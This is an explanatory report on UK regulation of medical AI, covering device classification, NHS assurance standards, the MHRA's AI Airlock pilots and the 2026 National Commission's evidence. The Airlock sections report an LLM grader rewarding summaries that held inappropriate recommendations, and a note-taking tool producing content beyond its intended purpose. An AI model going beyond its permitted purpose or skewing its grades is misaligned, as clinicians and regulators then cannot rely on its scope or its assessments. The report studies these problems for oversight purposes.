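# Gaps in UK healthcare AI regulation: the National Commission's 2026 findings and recommendations

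## How the UK regulated medical AI before the Commission

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medicines and medical devices in the UK, launched the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, an expert advisory body, on 26 September 2025. The Commission's report, *Recommendations for a future regulatory framework*, was published on 10 September 2026 with 44 recommendations. *UK Government Backs Plan for Healthcare AI Regulation* (Robinson, 2026) reports that the government accepted all of them on 6 October. The Commission could not change the law itself, and companies that sell medical AI in Britain still mostly work under the rules it set out to review.

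Parliament never passed a separate statute for medical AI. The law on medical devices, which also governs bandages and hip replacements, applies to any software with a medical purpose, whether or not it uses AI. Other laws and standards cover patient data, research, NHS purchasing, the running of hospitals and the conduct of clinicians, and several bodies are responsible for them.

### How software becomes a medical device

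The central law is *The Medical Devices Regulations 2002*. Its definition of a medical device covers instruments, appliances, materials and software that the manufacturer intends to be used on human beings for one of several purposes: diagnosing, preventing, monitoring, treating or alleviating disease; doing much the same for an injury or disability; investigating, replacing or modifying the anatomy or a physiological process; or controlling conception. The product must also not achieve its main effect by pharmacological, immunological or metabolic means, which excludes medicines. Software easily meets this condition, so whether it counts as a medical device usually depends on its intended purpose.

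For nearly all devices, the "intended purpose" is the use that the manufacturer describes on the label, in the instructions or in promotional material. If two companies sold programs built on the same model and only one advertised its program for detecting disease, only that program would be a medical device. The developer is the first to judge whether its product is a medical device, and the AI and Digital Regulations Service, an official advice website for developers and NHS buyers, tells developers that this is their responsibility.

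A product can also become a medical device after launch. In its guidance on ambient voice technology (software that listens to a consultation and produces a transcript, summary or letter), the MHRA notes that a manufacturer may release a product with no medical purpose and then add functions until it meets the definition of a device. The MHRA therefore expects manufacturers to reassess whether a product is a device each time they change it.

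The definition of "manufacturer" matters just as much for AI, because the company that trains a model is often not the one that sells the medical product. The manufacturer is whoever is responsible for designing, making, packaging and labelling a device before it goes on the market under their own name. Anyone who takes a ready-made product, assigns it a medical purpose and markets it under their own name is also a manufacturer. Under this definition, a start-up that buys access to a general language model and sells it to clinics as a diagnostic aid takes on the manufacturer's duties.

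Much of the AI used in healthcare falls outside the medical device rules. MHRA's *Call for Evidence* (2025), issued on the Commission's behalf, describes automated systems that invite patients to screening and book their appointments, and cites a survey in which just under one in ten people named chatbots as their most-used source of health information. It also states that some healthcare AI tools do not qualify as devices. Data protection law still applies to these tools when they handle personal data, but the device rules on evidence, marking and registration do not.

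### Risk classes and who checks them

Once a product counts as a device, its risk class determines who has to examine it. The January 2025 version of the government's guidance *Medical devices* describes Class I as generally low risk, Classes IIa and IIb as medium and Class III as high. A manufacturer works out the class from the product's intended purpose and from facts such as how long it stays in use, whether it enters the body and whether it contains a medicinal substance. Several of those facts matter little for standalone software, whose class depends largely on what its maker says it is for. Powered implants and in vitro diagnostic devices (tests that laboratories or patients run on specimens such as blood) each have their own part of the Regulations.

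For most Class I devices, the manufacturer carries out the entire assessment. The MHRA's *Guidance on Class I medical devices* sets out the steps. The manufacturer confirms that the product belongs in Class I and checks it against the "essential requirements", the safety and performance conditions that the Regulations take from EU law. It carries out a clinical evaluation, notifies the MHRA if it proposes to run a clinical investigation, and prepares technical documentation. Then it draws up a declaration of conformity and puts the UKCA mark on the device. It must also register the device with the MHRA before selling it.

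No outside organisation examines the evidence for a Class I device before its first sale, unless the device is sterile or has a measuring function. Manufacturers of those devices need an approved body, but only for a narrow check. For a sterile product, according to an MHRA flow chart, it covers only the aspects of manufacture that secure and maintain sterility.

An approved body is an independent organisation that the MHRA has designated to assess devices for the market in Great Britain (England, Scotland and Wales). Every general medical device in Class IIa, IIb or III needs one. Its assessors review the clinical evidence, how the manufacturer manages risk, the manufacturing process, and the labelling and instructions. They also examine the quality management system, which is the company's procedures for designing, testing and correcting its products. If the manufacturer complies, the approved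 body issues a certificate. The manufacturer then adds the UKCA mark and the approved body's identification number, and registers itself and the device, as the AI and Digital Regulations Service explains in *UKCA marking requirements for medical devices*. If the device changes after that, the manufacturer must reassess whether it still meets the requirements.

The MHRA itself decides whether to license a medicine, but it does not normally examine a medical device before sale. According to its *Regulating medical devices in the UK*, it designates and monitors the bodies that do, requires manufacturers to register, carries out market surveillance, and can make decisions about a product's marketing and supply.

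### The UKCA and CE marks

By putting the UKCA ("UK Conformity Assessed") mark on a device, a manufacturer attests that it meets the 2002 Regulations. The CE mark is the equivalent for EU law. Where EU law requires an outside assessment, a "notified body" recognised by the EU carries it out. Since leaving the EU, Great Britain has accepted either mark, but a device with only a UKCA mark cannot be sold in the EU.

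More than 90% of the devices registered for use in the UK carry the CE mark, according to Healthcare Today's *Government confirms indefinite recognition of CE-marked medical devices* (2026). This figure covers devices of every kind, and AI products may well differ. A manufacturer with a valid CE mark registers with the MHRA and needs no further British assessment, so for most devices on the British market, any outside check before sale took place under EU rules.

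Great Britain and the EU now have different rules for medical devices. The requirements for the UKCA mark still derive from three EU directives of 1990, 1993 and 1998. The EU has replaced those directives with two regulations, one for general devices, which applied from May 2021, and one for in vitro diagnostics, which applied from May 2022. The UK's post-Brexit transition period had ended by then, and neither regulation became law in Great Britain.

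British acceptance of the CE mark was supposed to be temporary. Measures the government introduced in 2023 allowed general devices certified under the old directives onto the market until their certificates expired or 30 June 2028, whichever came sooner, and devices that met the newer EU regulations until 30 June 2030. On 21 October 2026 the MHRA announced that recognition would continue indefinitely for devices that comply with the current EU regulations, though this change still needs legislation (EconoTimes, *UK Plans Indefinite Recognition for Eligible CE-Marked Medical Devices*, 2026). The UKCA mark remains available as the domestic route.

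### One chest X-ray tool, from training data to sale

A hypothetical company in Leeds wants to build software that analyses chest X-rays and flags those that may show lung cancer, so that a radiologist looks at them first. In this example, the software falls in Class IIa and the company chooses the UKCA route.

The company asks an NHS hospital for X-rays to train the software. If the images or the records attached to them can identify patients, data protection law applies, and the Information Commissioner enforces it. The hospital and the company should set out their responsibilities in a written data sharing agreement. They should also complete a data protection impact assessment, which describes the risks to the people whose data they plan to use and how they will reduce those risks. If the project counts as research and takes place in NHS hospitals in England, it also needs approval from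 the Health Research Authority (HRA), which oversees the ethics committees that review health research there.

The company must also write down the product's intended purpose. The AI and Digital Regulations Service's *Understanding UK MDR 2002 regulations for medical devices* advises developers to consider the Regulations while the product is still a concept, because how they apply affects the engineering and the evidence required. "Flags possible lung cancer for a radiologist to review first" is a different claim from "rules out lung cancer", and the company must hold clinical data to support whichever claim it makes. Some of that data may come from published studies of a similar product if the company can show that the two are equivalent. If the company runs its own clinical investigation, it must tell the MHRA at least 60 days before starting. An ethics committee also considers the study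 from the participants' point of view.

The company submits its evidence on clinical performance, risk and quality management to an approved body, whose assessors review it. If the assessors are satisfied, the body issues a certificate, and the company marks the product and registers it with the MHRA. A company based outside the UK must also appoint a "UK responsible person", who registers the product on its behalf, keeps the technical documents available for inspection and passes on complaints about suspected incidents.

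The software may now lawfully be sold in Great Britain, but no hospital has to buy it. The device assessment does not cover whether the software is worth the NHS's money. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) assesses that for the technologies it chooses to evaluate. According to the MHRA's summary of the system, a NICE recommendation can lead to funding and use across the NHS. A manufacturer does not need one to sell its software.

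### What the hospital checks

A hospital in England that wants the tool has to deal with two clinical safety standards, both of which require a risk assessment. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer of a health IT system, and DCB0160 applies to the organisation that deploys it. According to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, DCB0129 requires the company to run a proportionate process for managing clinical risk, maintain safety documentation and appoint a clinical safety officer. One obvious hazard of the X-ray tool is that it could fail to flag a cancer. The company has to consider how its design might cause that, while the hospital has to consider what would happen next, given its own reporting queue and staffing.

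Compliance with the NHS standards DCB0129 and DCB0160 is a legal duty under the Health and Social Care Act 2012, as the charity Patient Safety Learning notes in *NHS England review of digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. A company that has already followed ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, must still meet DCB0129 where it applies. The AI and Digital Regulations Service says this is not duplication, because DCB0129 contains obligations that ISO 14971 does not fully cover. NHS England is reviewing both NHS standards, and the public consultation for its *Review of digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* ran from 29 June 2026 to 11 September, the day after the Commission reported.

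The hospital's buyers also ask for a completed form under the *Digital Technology Assessment Criteria* (DTAC), NHS England's common checklist for digital health products. It covers five areas:

- clinical safety
- data protection
- technical security
- interoperability (whether the product can exchange data with other systems)
- usability and accessibility

The manufacturer fills in the form and updates it for each version of the product. The hospital carries out the assessment, and NHS England expects it to assign a suitable specialist to each part, such as a clinical safety officer to the first and an information governance manager to the second. The checks apply even when a company offers its product on trial, outside normal procurement. After an upgrade, the hospital should reassess whatever has changed.

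NHS England introduced the current DTAC form on 24 February 2026, with 25% fewer questions, and told manufacturers and buyers to stop using the old one from 6 April. It also dropped a requirement that the named clinical safety officer take NHS training. DTAC is not itself a legal requirement. The AI and Digital Regulations Service's *Using the Digital Technology Assessment Criteria (DTAC)* classes it as best practice, but also as an "essential activity" for anyone who hopes to sell to the NHS. DTAC does not replace device certification, so the Leeds company needs both. It may also have to complete NHS England's separate questionnaire for medical devices and, if the product touches patient data or NHS systems, a data security self-assessment.

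DTAC covers software products, including those that run alongside hardware, but not software embedded in a machine. If the Leeds company sold its algorithm to a scanner maker who built it into the scanner's onboard software, the device regulations would apply to it but DTAC would not.

Once the tool is in use, regulation focuses on the hospital and its staff. The Care Quality Commission registers and inspects providers of health and social care in England. It checks whether the hospital provides safe care with whatever equipment it uses, but does not certify software. The radiologist who acts on a flag or overrules it answers to the General Medical Council, and the radiographer who took the image answers to the Health and Care Professions Council. These regulators set professional standards and can restrict or end a clinician's right to practise. The Professional Standards Authority, which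 oversees them, has been bringing them together to discuss AI, as it reported in *PSA welcomes National AI Commission report* (2026). The manufacturer must continue to monitor the product and report serious incidents to the MHRA.

### Northern Ireland and the devolved governments

The UKCA mark would not allow the Leeds company to supply its product to a hospital in Belfast, because Northern Ireland follows EU law on medical devices. It does so because the UK's post-Brexit arrangements with the EU give it access to both the UK internal market and the EU single market. Goods can cross from Northern Ireland into the Republic of Ireland without checks at the land border, which works only if they already meet EU standards. The EU regulation on general devices has applied in Northern Ireland since 26 May 2021, and the regulation on in vitro diagnostics since 26 May 2022.

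To sell in Northern Ireland, the company needs a CE mark and an authorised representative based there or in the EU. A UK notified body can assess the product for the Northern Irish market, but the EU does not recognise that assessment, and the letters "UKNI" must accompany the CE mark. The newer EU regulation also moved some devices from Class I into classes that require a notified body. A manufacturer that lawfully declares its own product compliant in Great Britain may therefore need an outside assessment to sell it in Northern Ireland. The MHRA remains responsible for post-market surveillance in Northern Ireland, so manufacturers report incidents there to the MHRA, as in the rest of the UK.

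The device rules are the same in Scotland and Wales as in England, because the Westminster Parliament keeps control of that law. Health services are devolved, and the governments in Edinburgh, Cardiff and Belfast are each responsible for their own. Data protection law and the General Medical Council's remit cover the whole UK, but DTAC and the two DCB standards are NHS England's, and the Care Quality Commission has no role outside England. A hospital in Glasgow could buy the X-ray tool with the same UKCA certificate as a hospital in Leeds, but its purchasing checks would be those of the Scottish health service, and Healthcare Improvement Scotland would inspect its wards.

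## Reforms tried between 2021 and early 2026

The MHRA knew that these rules fitted AI badly long before it set up the Commission. In September 2021 it announced the *Software and AI as a Medical Device Change Programme*, a plan to adapt device regulation to software. It set out the details a year later in the *Software and AI as a Medical Device Change Programme roadmap*. Most of the promised changes were guidance, but a minority needed legislation, and by spring 2026 the most important of those existed only in draft.

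### The problems on the 2022 list

The roadmap had eleven work packages, eight on software in general and three on AI. In it the MHRA described these problems, among others:

- Developers could not easily tell which software counted as a medical device.
- The 2002 Regulations did not place software in risk classes that matched the harm it could do.
- Manufacturers update software often, and the procedures for managing changes were too cumbersome to keep up. A model that nobody updates can also become less accurate as the data it receives changes.
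- An AI product might work less well for some groups of patients, particularly if they were under-represented in its data.
- The MHRA received few reports of incidents involving software, and people often failed to report incidents that they should have. One reason was that they overlooked indirect harm, such as a wrong treatment decision based on a program's output.
- Users might systematically misread the output, and manufacturers' evidence often failed to address this.

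The roadmap also described an "airlock process" for software whose makers struggle to gather enough evidence before sale. The MHRA would let such software onto the market early, for a limited period and under continuous monitoring, while evidence about its risks accumulated. The MHRA later reused the name for its AI Airlock, a testing programme that began in 2024 and does not give products early access to the market. The original idea is close to the staged authorisation that the Commission proposed in 2026, in which a new product is first used under supervision and with limits.

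### What the MHRA published

The MHRA planned to publish first drafts of five items by the end of 2022, including guidance on bias and a paper on AI that changes over time. Some of the programme's output did appear. In October 2021 the MHRA and its American and Canadian counterparts issued ten principles of good machine learning practice, one of which is that data should represent the intended patients. Principles for planned changes to AI devices followed in October 2023, and fuller material on transparency followed in June 2024. The law firm Taylor Wessing summed these up as "Principles, not laws (for now)" in *The current position of the MHRA on regulating software and AI*. The MHRA also published guidance on how to write an intended purpose and how to report incidents involving software.

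These documents set out what the regulator considered good practice for manufacturers, but none of them moved a product into a higher class or required an outside body to examine it. In October 2025, four years into the programme, the MHRA still described its guidance on AI devices as in development.

### The 2021 Act and the delayed rewrite

After Brexit, Britain needed a domestic power to amend its EU-derived device regulations. The Medicines and Medical Devices Act 2021 supplied one by allowing the Secretary of State to amend the 2002 Regulations through secondary legislation, which takes far less parliamentary time than a new Act. Ministers could therefore change the risk classes for software this way, subject to the conditions shown in the preamble to one draft instrument, *The Medical Devices (Amendment) (Great Britain) Regulations 2025*. The minister must consult the public and pursue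 the overarching objective of safeguarding public health, and each House of Parliament must approve the draft.

In 2021, the MHRA consulted on a complete rewrite of the medical device regulations, with 15 chapters of proposals, and the government published its response in June 2022. Some respondents wanted the law to define both AI and planned changes to software. According to *Chapter 10 Software as a medical device*, the government committed to defining only "software": "A set of instructions that processes input data and creates output data". Within months, the MHRA had delayed the new regulations by 12 months, as the law firm Walker Morris noted in *Software and AI as a medical device*.

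More postponements followed. In April 2024 the MHRA was still asking businesses what the changes would cost them. In December 2024 it published another roadmap, this time dividing the rewrite into phases. New rules on post-market surveillance came into force in June 2025, but the pre-sale rules, including those on classification, were deferred to a second instrument.

*Implementation of the future regulations* gives the official reason for phasing the reforms, which is to let the system prepare and to reduce the risk of disrupting supplies to patients. That risk is plausible, since some makers of CE-marked devices might leave the British market if selling there required much extra work. It explains the slow progress on guidance less well, because guidance imposes no new legal requirement.

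The MHRA published the second instrument in draft in May 2026. Its *Questionnaire on the Impacts of The Medical Devices (Amendment) Regulations 2026* (2026) describes new cybersecurity requirements, a legal route for planned software changes, and classification rules intended to match scrutiny more closely to risk. The law firm Latham & Watkins concluded in *MHRA Publishes Draft Amendment to the UK Medical Devices Regulations* (2026) that standalone medical software would generally remain in Class I under the new rules, where manufacturers mostly assess themselves. The MHRA had promised in 2022 to legislate on how such software is classified. The firm expected the regulations to be adopted in December 2026 and to take effect in June 2027.

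### The AI Airlock pilot

While the legislation stalled, the MHRA began testing real products to find where the existing rules caused trouble. It announced the AI Airlock in May 2024 as the UK's first regulatory sandbox for AI medical devices. In a sandbox, companies and regulators work through a product's problems together under controlled conditions. The Airlock used expert workshops, computer-based tests, and hospital tests in which the AI's output did not affect patients' care.

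About 40 organisations applied during a two-week window that autumn, and more than three-quarters of them had 50 employees or fewer. Two MHRA reviewers assessed each application. A product had to offer a potential benefit to patients, be innovative, raise a regulatory challenge and be ready for testing. The MHRA shortlisted nine applicants and chose five, one of which later went into administration. The MHRA charged no fee, but companies paid for their own studies, according to its page on the *AI Airlock pilot cohort*.

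Applicants most often mentioned difficulty working out whether their product was a medical device. Three of the four remaining companies wanted to explore this question, but the MHRA left it out of the pilot because time was short and other regulatory partners were expected to examine it. The *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025) instead describes four tests on newer problems.

Philips was developing AutoImpression, which drafts the summary at the end of a radiology report. It tested whether artificial patient data could help to show that such a product works, an issue the 2002 Regulations do not address. Philips used a large language model (LLM, the kind of AI behind chatbots) to write 4,000 artificial radiology reports, and had another LLM grade the summaries. Two radiologists then checked a sample of the grades. They agreed with the LLM's scores 84% of the time for clarity,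 but only 65% of the time for completeness. The LLM also gave higher marks to summaries that contained recommendations, even inappropriate ones. The MHRA warned that an AI may share the errors of the AI it is checking. The test did not establish whether AutoImpression's summaries were clinically accurate.

AutoMedica's SmartGuideline answers clinicians' questions using official guidance. The company tested whether retrieving the relevant passages before answering would prevent hallucinations (plausible but false statements). In 436 answers, SmartGuideline produced none, while ChatGPT-4o produced 23. An earlier version of SmartGuideline also avoided hallucinations but failed to answer 8.5% of questions. The later version cut that to 1.1%, though it could still answer a question in one wording and fail on another. A manufacturer that reports only its hallucination rate could therefore conceal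 how often its product gives no answer.

OncoFlow extracts information from cancer patients' records and matches it to treatment guidelines. Its developers expected simple rule-based software to be easier to explain and LLMs to perform better. The rule-based software performed too poorly to be a realistic alternative, while the best LLM set-up extracted data with up to 90% accuracy. In a survey of 16 clinicians, three-quarters said it was extremely important to understand the AI's reasoning. The Regulations do not mention explainability, and the pilot did not establish how much explanation is enough.

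The fourth company, Newton's Tree, makes FAMOS, a dashboard that monitors other companies' AI. FAMOS tracked chest X-ray tools at hospitals in Leeds and Glasgow. In Glasgow, the people reading the X-rays agreed with the AI more over time, which may be a sign of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without checking it. In Leeds, agreement stayed fairly stable. The Glasgow readers were all trainees, and some worked at night, whereas most of the Leeds readers had over ten years' experience and all worked office hours. These were interim results from eight readers, and a single person could have caused the trend. Still, the dashboard revealed a change that might never have produced an incident report. At a related workshop, participants could not say who should act on such a warning.

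The MHRA drew 40 recommendations from the pilot, covering immediate changes and further research. The main ones called for guidance on artificial data, hallucinations, explanations and continuous monitoring. The MHRA also found, as it had in 2022, that clinicians and manufacturers underused the existing systems for reporting incidents. The evidence is limited because the MHRA's team did not examine the companies' technical files or test data, and several participants told independent evaluators from the University of Nottingham that the schedule was too short to explore the problems fully.

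### Phase 2 of the Airlock

Phase 2 ran from April 2025 to May 2026, according to the MHRA's page for the *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report*. This time the MHRA chose three regulatory problems to examine, using seven products selected from 51 applications. Three of the products went through all the testing environments, while the other four took part only in workshops.

| Product | What it does | Question |
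|---|---|---|
| Tortus | Writes notes from consultations | When does note-taking become clinical advice? |
| Nu & Aegis (Numan) | Supports and monitors people losing weight | When does a wellness product become a medical device? |
| Safe Summarisation (NHS England) | Drafts hospital discharge summaries | How can an NHS data platform support monitoring and planned updates? |
| Eye2Gene | Helps detect genetic eye disease | How can a company monitor a product when patients are rare? |
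| DeepX AI | Sorts skin lesions by cancer risk | How can monitoring detect worse performance on some skin tones? |
| PANProfiler Colorectal (Panakeia) | Analyses tissue slides for cancer | Which measures of accuracy should count? |
| Octopath | Analyses tissue slides for cancer | How should a company evaluate and update such a tool? |

Without active safeguards, about 39% of Tortus's real-world notes showed signs of content outside the product's intended purpose. With safeguards, the figure was 20%. One safeguard, against users who try to manipulate the software, had worked well in computer tests but made no significant difference in real use, because clinicians were not trying to manipulate it. Content outside the intended purpose matters because the product's regulation depends on that purpose, and an LLM can go beyond it without anyone at the company deciding to add a function.

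Numan's product raised a similar problem through its design. Workshop participants were comfortable treating general advice on diet as wellness support, but not when the software remembered a user's history and interpreted their test results, even though each feature seemed low-risk by itself. Participants initially paid attention to disclaimers and wording, but relied much more on what the product did once they saw realistic examples. Members of the Airlock's expert committee also pointed out that nobody verifies the intended purpose of a Class I device when it enters the market. They suggested publishing statements of intended purpose alongside registrations.

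Octopath, one of the two pathology products, raised the separate question of what a regulator should compare an AI with. Its developers reported that it found 32% more dividing cells than pathologists did, and molecular staining supported many of the extra detections. If those detections are correct, a test that treats the pathologists' count as the truth would wrongly count them as errors. A new version of Panakeia's product, the other pathology tool, performed better without any change to its purpose or risk class, but current guidance did not make clear when such an improvement needs a fresh assessment.

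The other three products exposed gaps in monitoring. Eye2Gene has so few patients, and genetic confirmation is so often inconclusive, that a statistical change may have no clinical meaning. DeepX AI's overall accuracy could hide poor results for darker skin, and participants were unsure whether foreign or artificial data could make up for the lack of British examples. Participants also raised the possibility that clinicians would check Safe Summarisation's summaries less carefully as they came to trust them. They had not measured this effect, but it is consistent with what FAMOS had detected in Glasgow.

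The *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) ends with 31 recommendations for the MHRA, manufacturers, approved bodies and others. It again calls for clearer guidance on which software counts as a device and which updates are significant. The MHRA had promised guidance on both in 2022. The report is not formal guidance. Woodnewton, the research agency that evaluated phase 2, found that participants valued the programme, but their most consistent concern was that it should lead to clearer guidance and policy changes.

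### What was left for the Commission

The MHRA therefore already knew about several of the weaknesses that the Commission described in September 2026. The 2022 list included uncertainty about which products are devices, classes that do not reflect risk, poor procedures for updates and weak incident reporting. The phase 2 report notes that the draft route for planned changes covers only products that an approved body oversees, so it would not apply to Class I software.

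Generative AI accounts for much of what changed after 2022. The roadmap did not mention LLMs or hallucinations. It treated expanding a product's intended purpose as something a manufacturer does, whereas Tortus's notes went beyond their intended purpose through the model's own output. It also included no work on who should bear legal responsibility when AI contributes to harm. The Commission had more to add to the diagnosis of these newer problems. Describing the older ones again could add little, because ministers had held the necessary powers since 2021 but no one had decided who would act and by when.

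## The evidence the Commission gathered, September 2025 to June 2026

The government had already promised a new regulatory framework for medical devices before the MHRA launched the Commission. In its 10 Year Health Plan for England and its Life Sciences Sector Plan, it had committed to making the NHS the most AI-enabled health system in the world, with the new framework to support this. The launch announcement, MHRA's *New Commission to help accelerate NHS use of AI*, presented the Commission mainly as a way to get new tools into the NHS sooner. It gave AI assistants for doctors as its example of a technology that regulatory uncertainty was holding back.

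### Members and their interests

Alastair Denniston, who chaired the Commission, is a consultant eye doctor in Birmingham and a professor of regulatory science. He also runs CERSI-AI, a UK centre that studies how to regulate AI in healthcare. His deputy, Henrietta Hughes, is a GP and the Patient Safety Commissioner for England, a post that involves investigating safety problems and speaking up for patients.

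They led a core group of 14 unpaid members, including a legal scholar, a senior official from Singapore's health regulator and a radiologist from a large American hospital group. The announcement had promised experts from technology companies such as Google and Microsoft, but no core member is listed as holding a post at either company. The closest link is Neil Lawrence, who holds the DeepMind professorship of machine learning at Cambridge and is chief scientist at Trent AI.

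Four working groups advised the core group, and their chairs were as follows:

- Technology: Neil Lawrence
- Health Systems: Henrietta Hughes
- Devolved Authorities: Cathie Sudlow of the University of Edinburgh
- Cross-Whitehall, for government departments: Lawrence Tallon, the MHRA's chief executive

ABHI, a trade association for health technology companies, contributed to the Technology group, as its regulation director said in MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026).

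The Commission had close ties to the MHRA, which calls it independent. The MHRA supplied the secretariat and one of the working group chairs. Paul Goldsmith, a core member, is a non-executive director of the MHRA and chairs its Regulatory and Safety Committee. Jennifer Dixon, another core member, is chief executive of the Health Foundation, the think tank that carried out much of the Commission's research. These roles are public, and it would be hard to assemble a panel of medical AI experts without some such ties. The ties matter most for questions about the MHRA's own record, such as why guidance it promised in 2022 had still not appeared.

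### What the commissioners debated

The core group met roughly once a month from 15 October 2025. The MHRA published short minutes, which summarise the discussion without attributing opinions to individual members. According to the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare's *Summary minutes* (2025), members at the first meeting discussed a document on "what good looks like" and agreed to plan a call for evidence. The minutes of the second meeting, in November, record that members agreed uncertainty about liability was a "significant blocker" to the adoption of AI.

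In December, commissioners considered a paper on the long-term development of AI, including artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that might match human health professionals in many areas of their work. According to the minutes, they agreed that regulation should be made ready for such systems now so that the NHS can deploy them quickly and safely. They spent the rest of the meeting on more immediate matters, including whether hospitals can monitor AI and who oversees products sold directly to the public.

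The Commission's most consequential discussion may have been on 28 January 2026. Members reached a consensus that manufacturers could supply some of their evidence after a product goes on sale instead of before, provided oversight of products in use became stronger. They also discussed a register of devices and "master files" for foundation models, the general-purpose models on which companies build specific products. Although members had not yet written their recommendations, Tallon told them at the same meeting that ministers would give the support needed to implement them. All this appears in the January minutes.

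The call for evidence closed on 2 February and the public workshops began in March, so the commissioners had settled on a central idea before they had most of the evidence. The idea did not come from the consultation, although the consultation could test it. The commissioners may have drawn it from their own expertise and from the working groups, which would be a reasonable way to start.

The next two meetings dealt with proposals that the chair described as prompts for discussion, not policies under development. One was "earned autonomy", under which a developer with a strong safety record would face a lighter process before sale. Members had mixed views. They thought the scheme would depend on how well a company monitored its products, and they asked for a clear statement of the problem it would solve. The February minutes describe the existing regulatory system as "already under significant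 strain".

In March the commissioners discussed hospitals, including a proposal for a body to accredit providers with good digital systems and governance as "AI-ready". These providers could then use new products earlier. Members said this should not reduce manufacturers' responsibility to show that their products are safe. According to the March minutes, the MHRA also told them about plans in which a manufacturer sets out changes to a device in advance.

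At a later meeting, the Commission discussed agentic AI, systems that plan and carry out tasks with little human supervision. Commissioners advised that these systems should progress as health professionals do, showing competence at simpler work before taking on riskier work, as the trade journal HSJ reported in *Judge advanced AI systems like doctors, says government review*. The Commission later recommended staged authorisation, which follows the same logic.

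### The call for evidence

The MHRA ran the call for evidence online from 19 December 2025 to 2 February 2026. Anyone could respond, and every question was optional. It had eight numbered policy questions, plus questions about the respondents. Four of the policy questions had fixed answers, and the other four allowed answers of up to 500 words each on improving the rules, monitoring products, sharing responsibility and assigning liability.

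On 11 June, the MHRA (2026) published a summary of the 761 responses it had received. Among respondents who said whether they were individuals or organisations, 511 (68%) were individuals and 238 (32%) were organisations. Of the individuals, 59% were patients, members of the public or healthcare professionals. The organisations included Microsoft, Johnson & Johnson, the Royal College of Nursing and Privacy International, and 62% of the organisations did not develop healthcare AI.

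In a five-part question, respondents rated how far they agreed or disagreed "that the current regulatory framework is sufficient" in different areas. The table gives the share who disagreed or strongly disagreed. For all respondents, the transparency figure comes from the MHRA's summary, and the other figures come from the news site HTN's report on that summary, *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026). The last column compares the groups that the MHRA analysed separately: patients and the public, healthcare professionals, healthcare providers and industry.

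| Area | All respondents | Lowest to highest group |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and performance standards | 73% | 58% to 81% |
| Transparency | 71% | 54% to 83% |
| Post-market surveillance | 65% | 61% to 68% |
| Data governance and data privacy | 61% | 37% to 82% |
| Requirements for clinical evidence | 61% | 57% to 65% |

The groups came closest to agreement on clinical evidence and on post-market surveillance, the collection and review of safety data once a device is in use. On both, a majority in every group thought the framework insufficient, including the companies that would have to do the extra work. This agreement is more persuasive than the larger overall share who thought the framework insufficient on safety standards, where 46% of patients and the public strongly disagreed that it was sufficient, compared with 5% of industry respondents.

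The Commission also asked respondents how much change the framework needed. More than 80% of every group wanted at least some change. Among healthcare professionals, providers and industry, most chose "significant reform" over a "complete overhaul". Patients and the public were almost evenly split between significant reform (34%) and an overhaul (35%). HTN reported these two figures as the views of all respondents, but the MHRA gives them for patients and the public only.

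In the written answers, some respondents, including manufacturers, wanted clearer guidance on keeping documents up to date as software changes. Others said that slow NHS purchasing held back promising products, a problem that device regulation alone cannot solve. The Faculty of Public Health, a professional body, asked the MHRA to make companies submit evidence on how well a product works for different groups of patients.

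Several respondents asked for a national system for reporting AI incidents. Some health professionals did not know that the Yellow Card scheme, the MHRA's system for reporting suspected problems with medicines and devices, already covers AI devices. This supports the MHRA's earlier finding that people underuse its reporting systems. The table also calls for caution, because some respondents who judged the framework insufficient may not have known what it contained.

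### Where patients, clinicians and industry disagreed

Respondents disagreed most over whether the rules are too strict or too lax. Among patients and the public, 77% called the framework "somewhat loose" or "too loose", while 65% of industry respondents called it "somewhat restrictive" or "too restrictive". Among healthcare professionals, 52% chose one of the loose options and 37% a restrictive one. Among healthcare providers, 38% chose a loose option and 48% a restrictive one.

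Both sides could be right, because the rules differ by product. A company can declare a Class I product compliant without any outside check, while the maker of a higher-risk product needs a certificate from an approved body. Both must then satisfy each hospital's buyers. Respondents had to rate all of this on a single scale from "too restrictive" to "too loose", so they could not answer that the rules were lax for some products and needlessly slow for others.

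That may also explain why most industry respondents said the framework restricted innovation, yet most also said its requirements for clinical evidence were insufficient. Companies may have meant that the requirements were unclear, since many of their written comments asked for clarity and proportionate rules. The fixed answers cannot confirm this, because "insufficient" could mean either too weak or too vague.

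Data privacy divided the groups almost as much. 82% of patients and the public found the framework insufficient, while 48% of industry respondents found it sufficient. Patients worried about consent and about companies profiting from NHS records, whereas industry wanted clearer ways to obtain data. Nearly everyone wanted better monitoring of AI in use, but some respondents warned that monitoring should not become a way for manufacturers to get confidential records. These two demands can conflict, because a manufacturer checking whether its product misses cancers needs to know which patients turned out to have cancer.

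All groups wanted humans to keep responsibility for clinical decisions. Patients saw a clinician's check as a safeguard, but clinicians were less confident that it would always work. In February and March 2026, the MHRA held online discussions with 117 people from 31 professional bodies and healthcare organisations. Participants warned that staff under time pressure may trust an AI too readily, that junior staff may hesitate to challenge it, and that trainees may never develop the skills to do so.

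The trade association techUK brought together eight organisations for an industry discussion on 2 February. They said that reports from clinicians would not be enough to reveal problems, and suggested building logs and monitoring into the products. Participants at this meeting and elsewhere also asked for clearer rules on who is liable for harm.

### National polling

People who answer government consultations are usually already interested in the subject, so the Commission also used surveys of the general population, which the Health Foundation analysed.

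In December 2025 the polling company Ipsos surveyed 2,214 UK adults from a panel that it recruits by choosing addresses at random. The MHRA and the Commission's leaders helped develop some of the questions. More than a quarter of respondents did not know where the NHS used AI. They were most comfortable with AI doing administrative work and least comfortable with it deciding which patients to treat first. Removing human oversight reduced support for every use, especially the riskier clinical ones. Many said AI must be at least as safe as the best health professionals, while a minority believed it would never be safe enough. Respondents put patient safety, accountability and explainability ahead of innovation and speed as aims of regulation.

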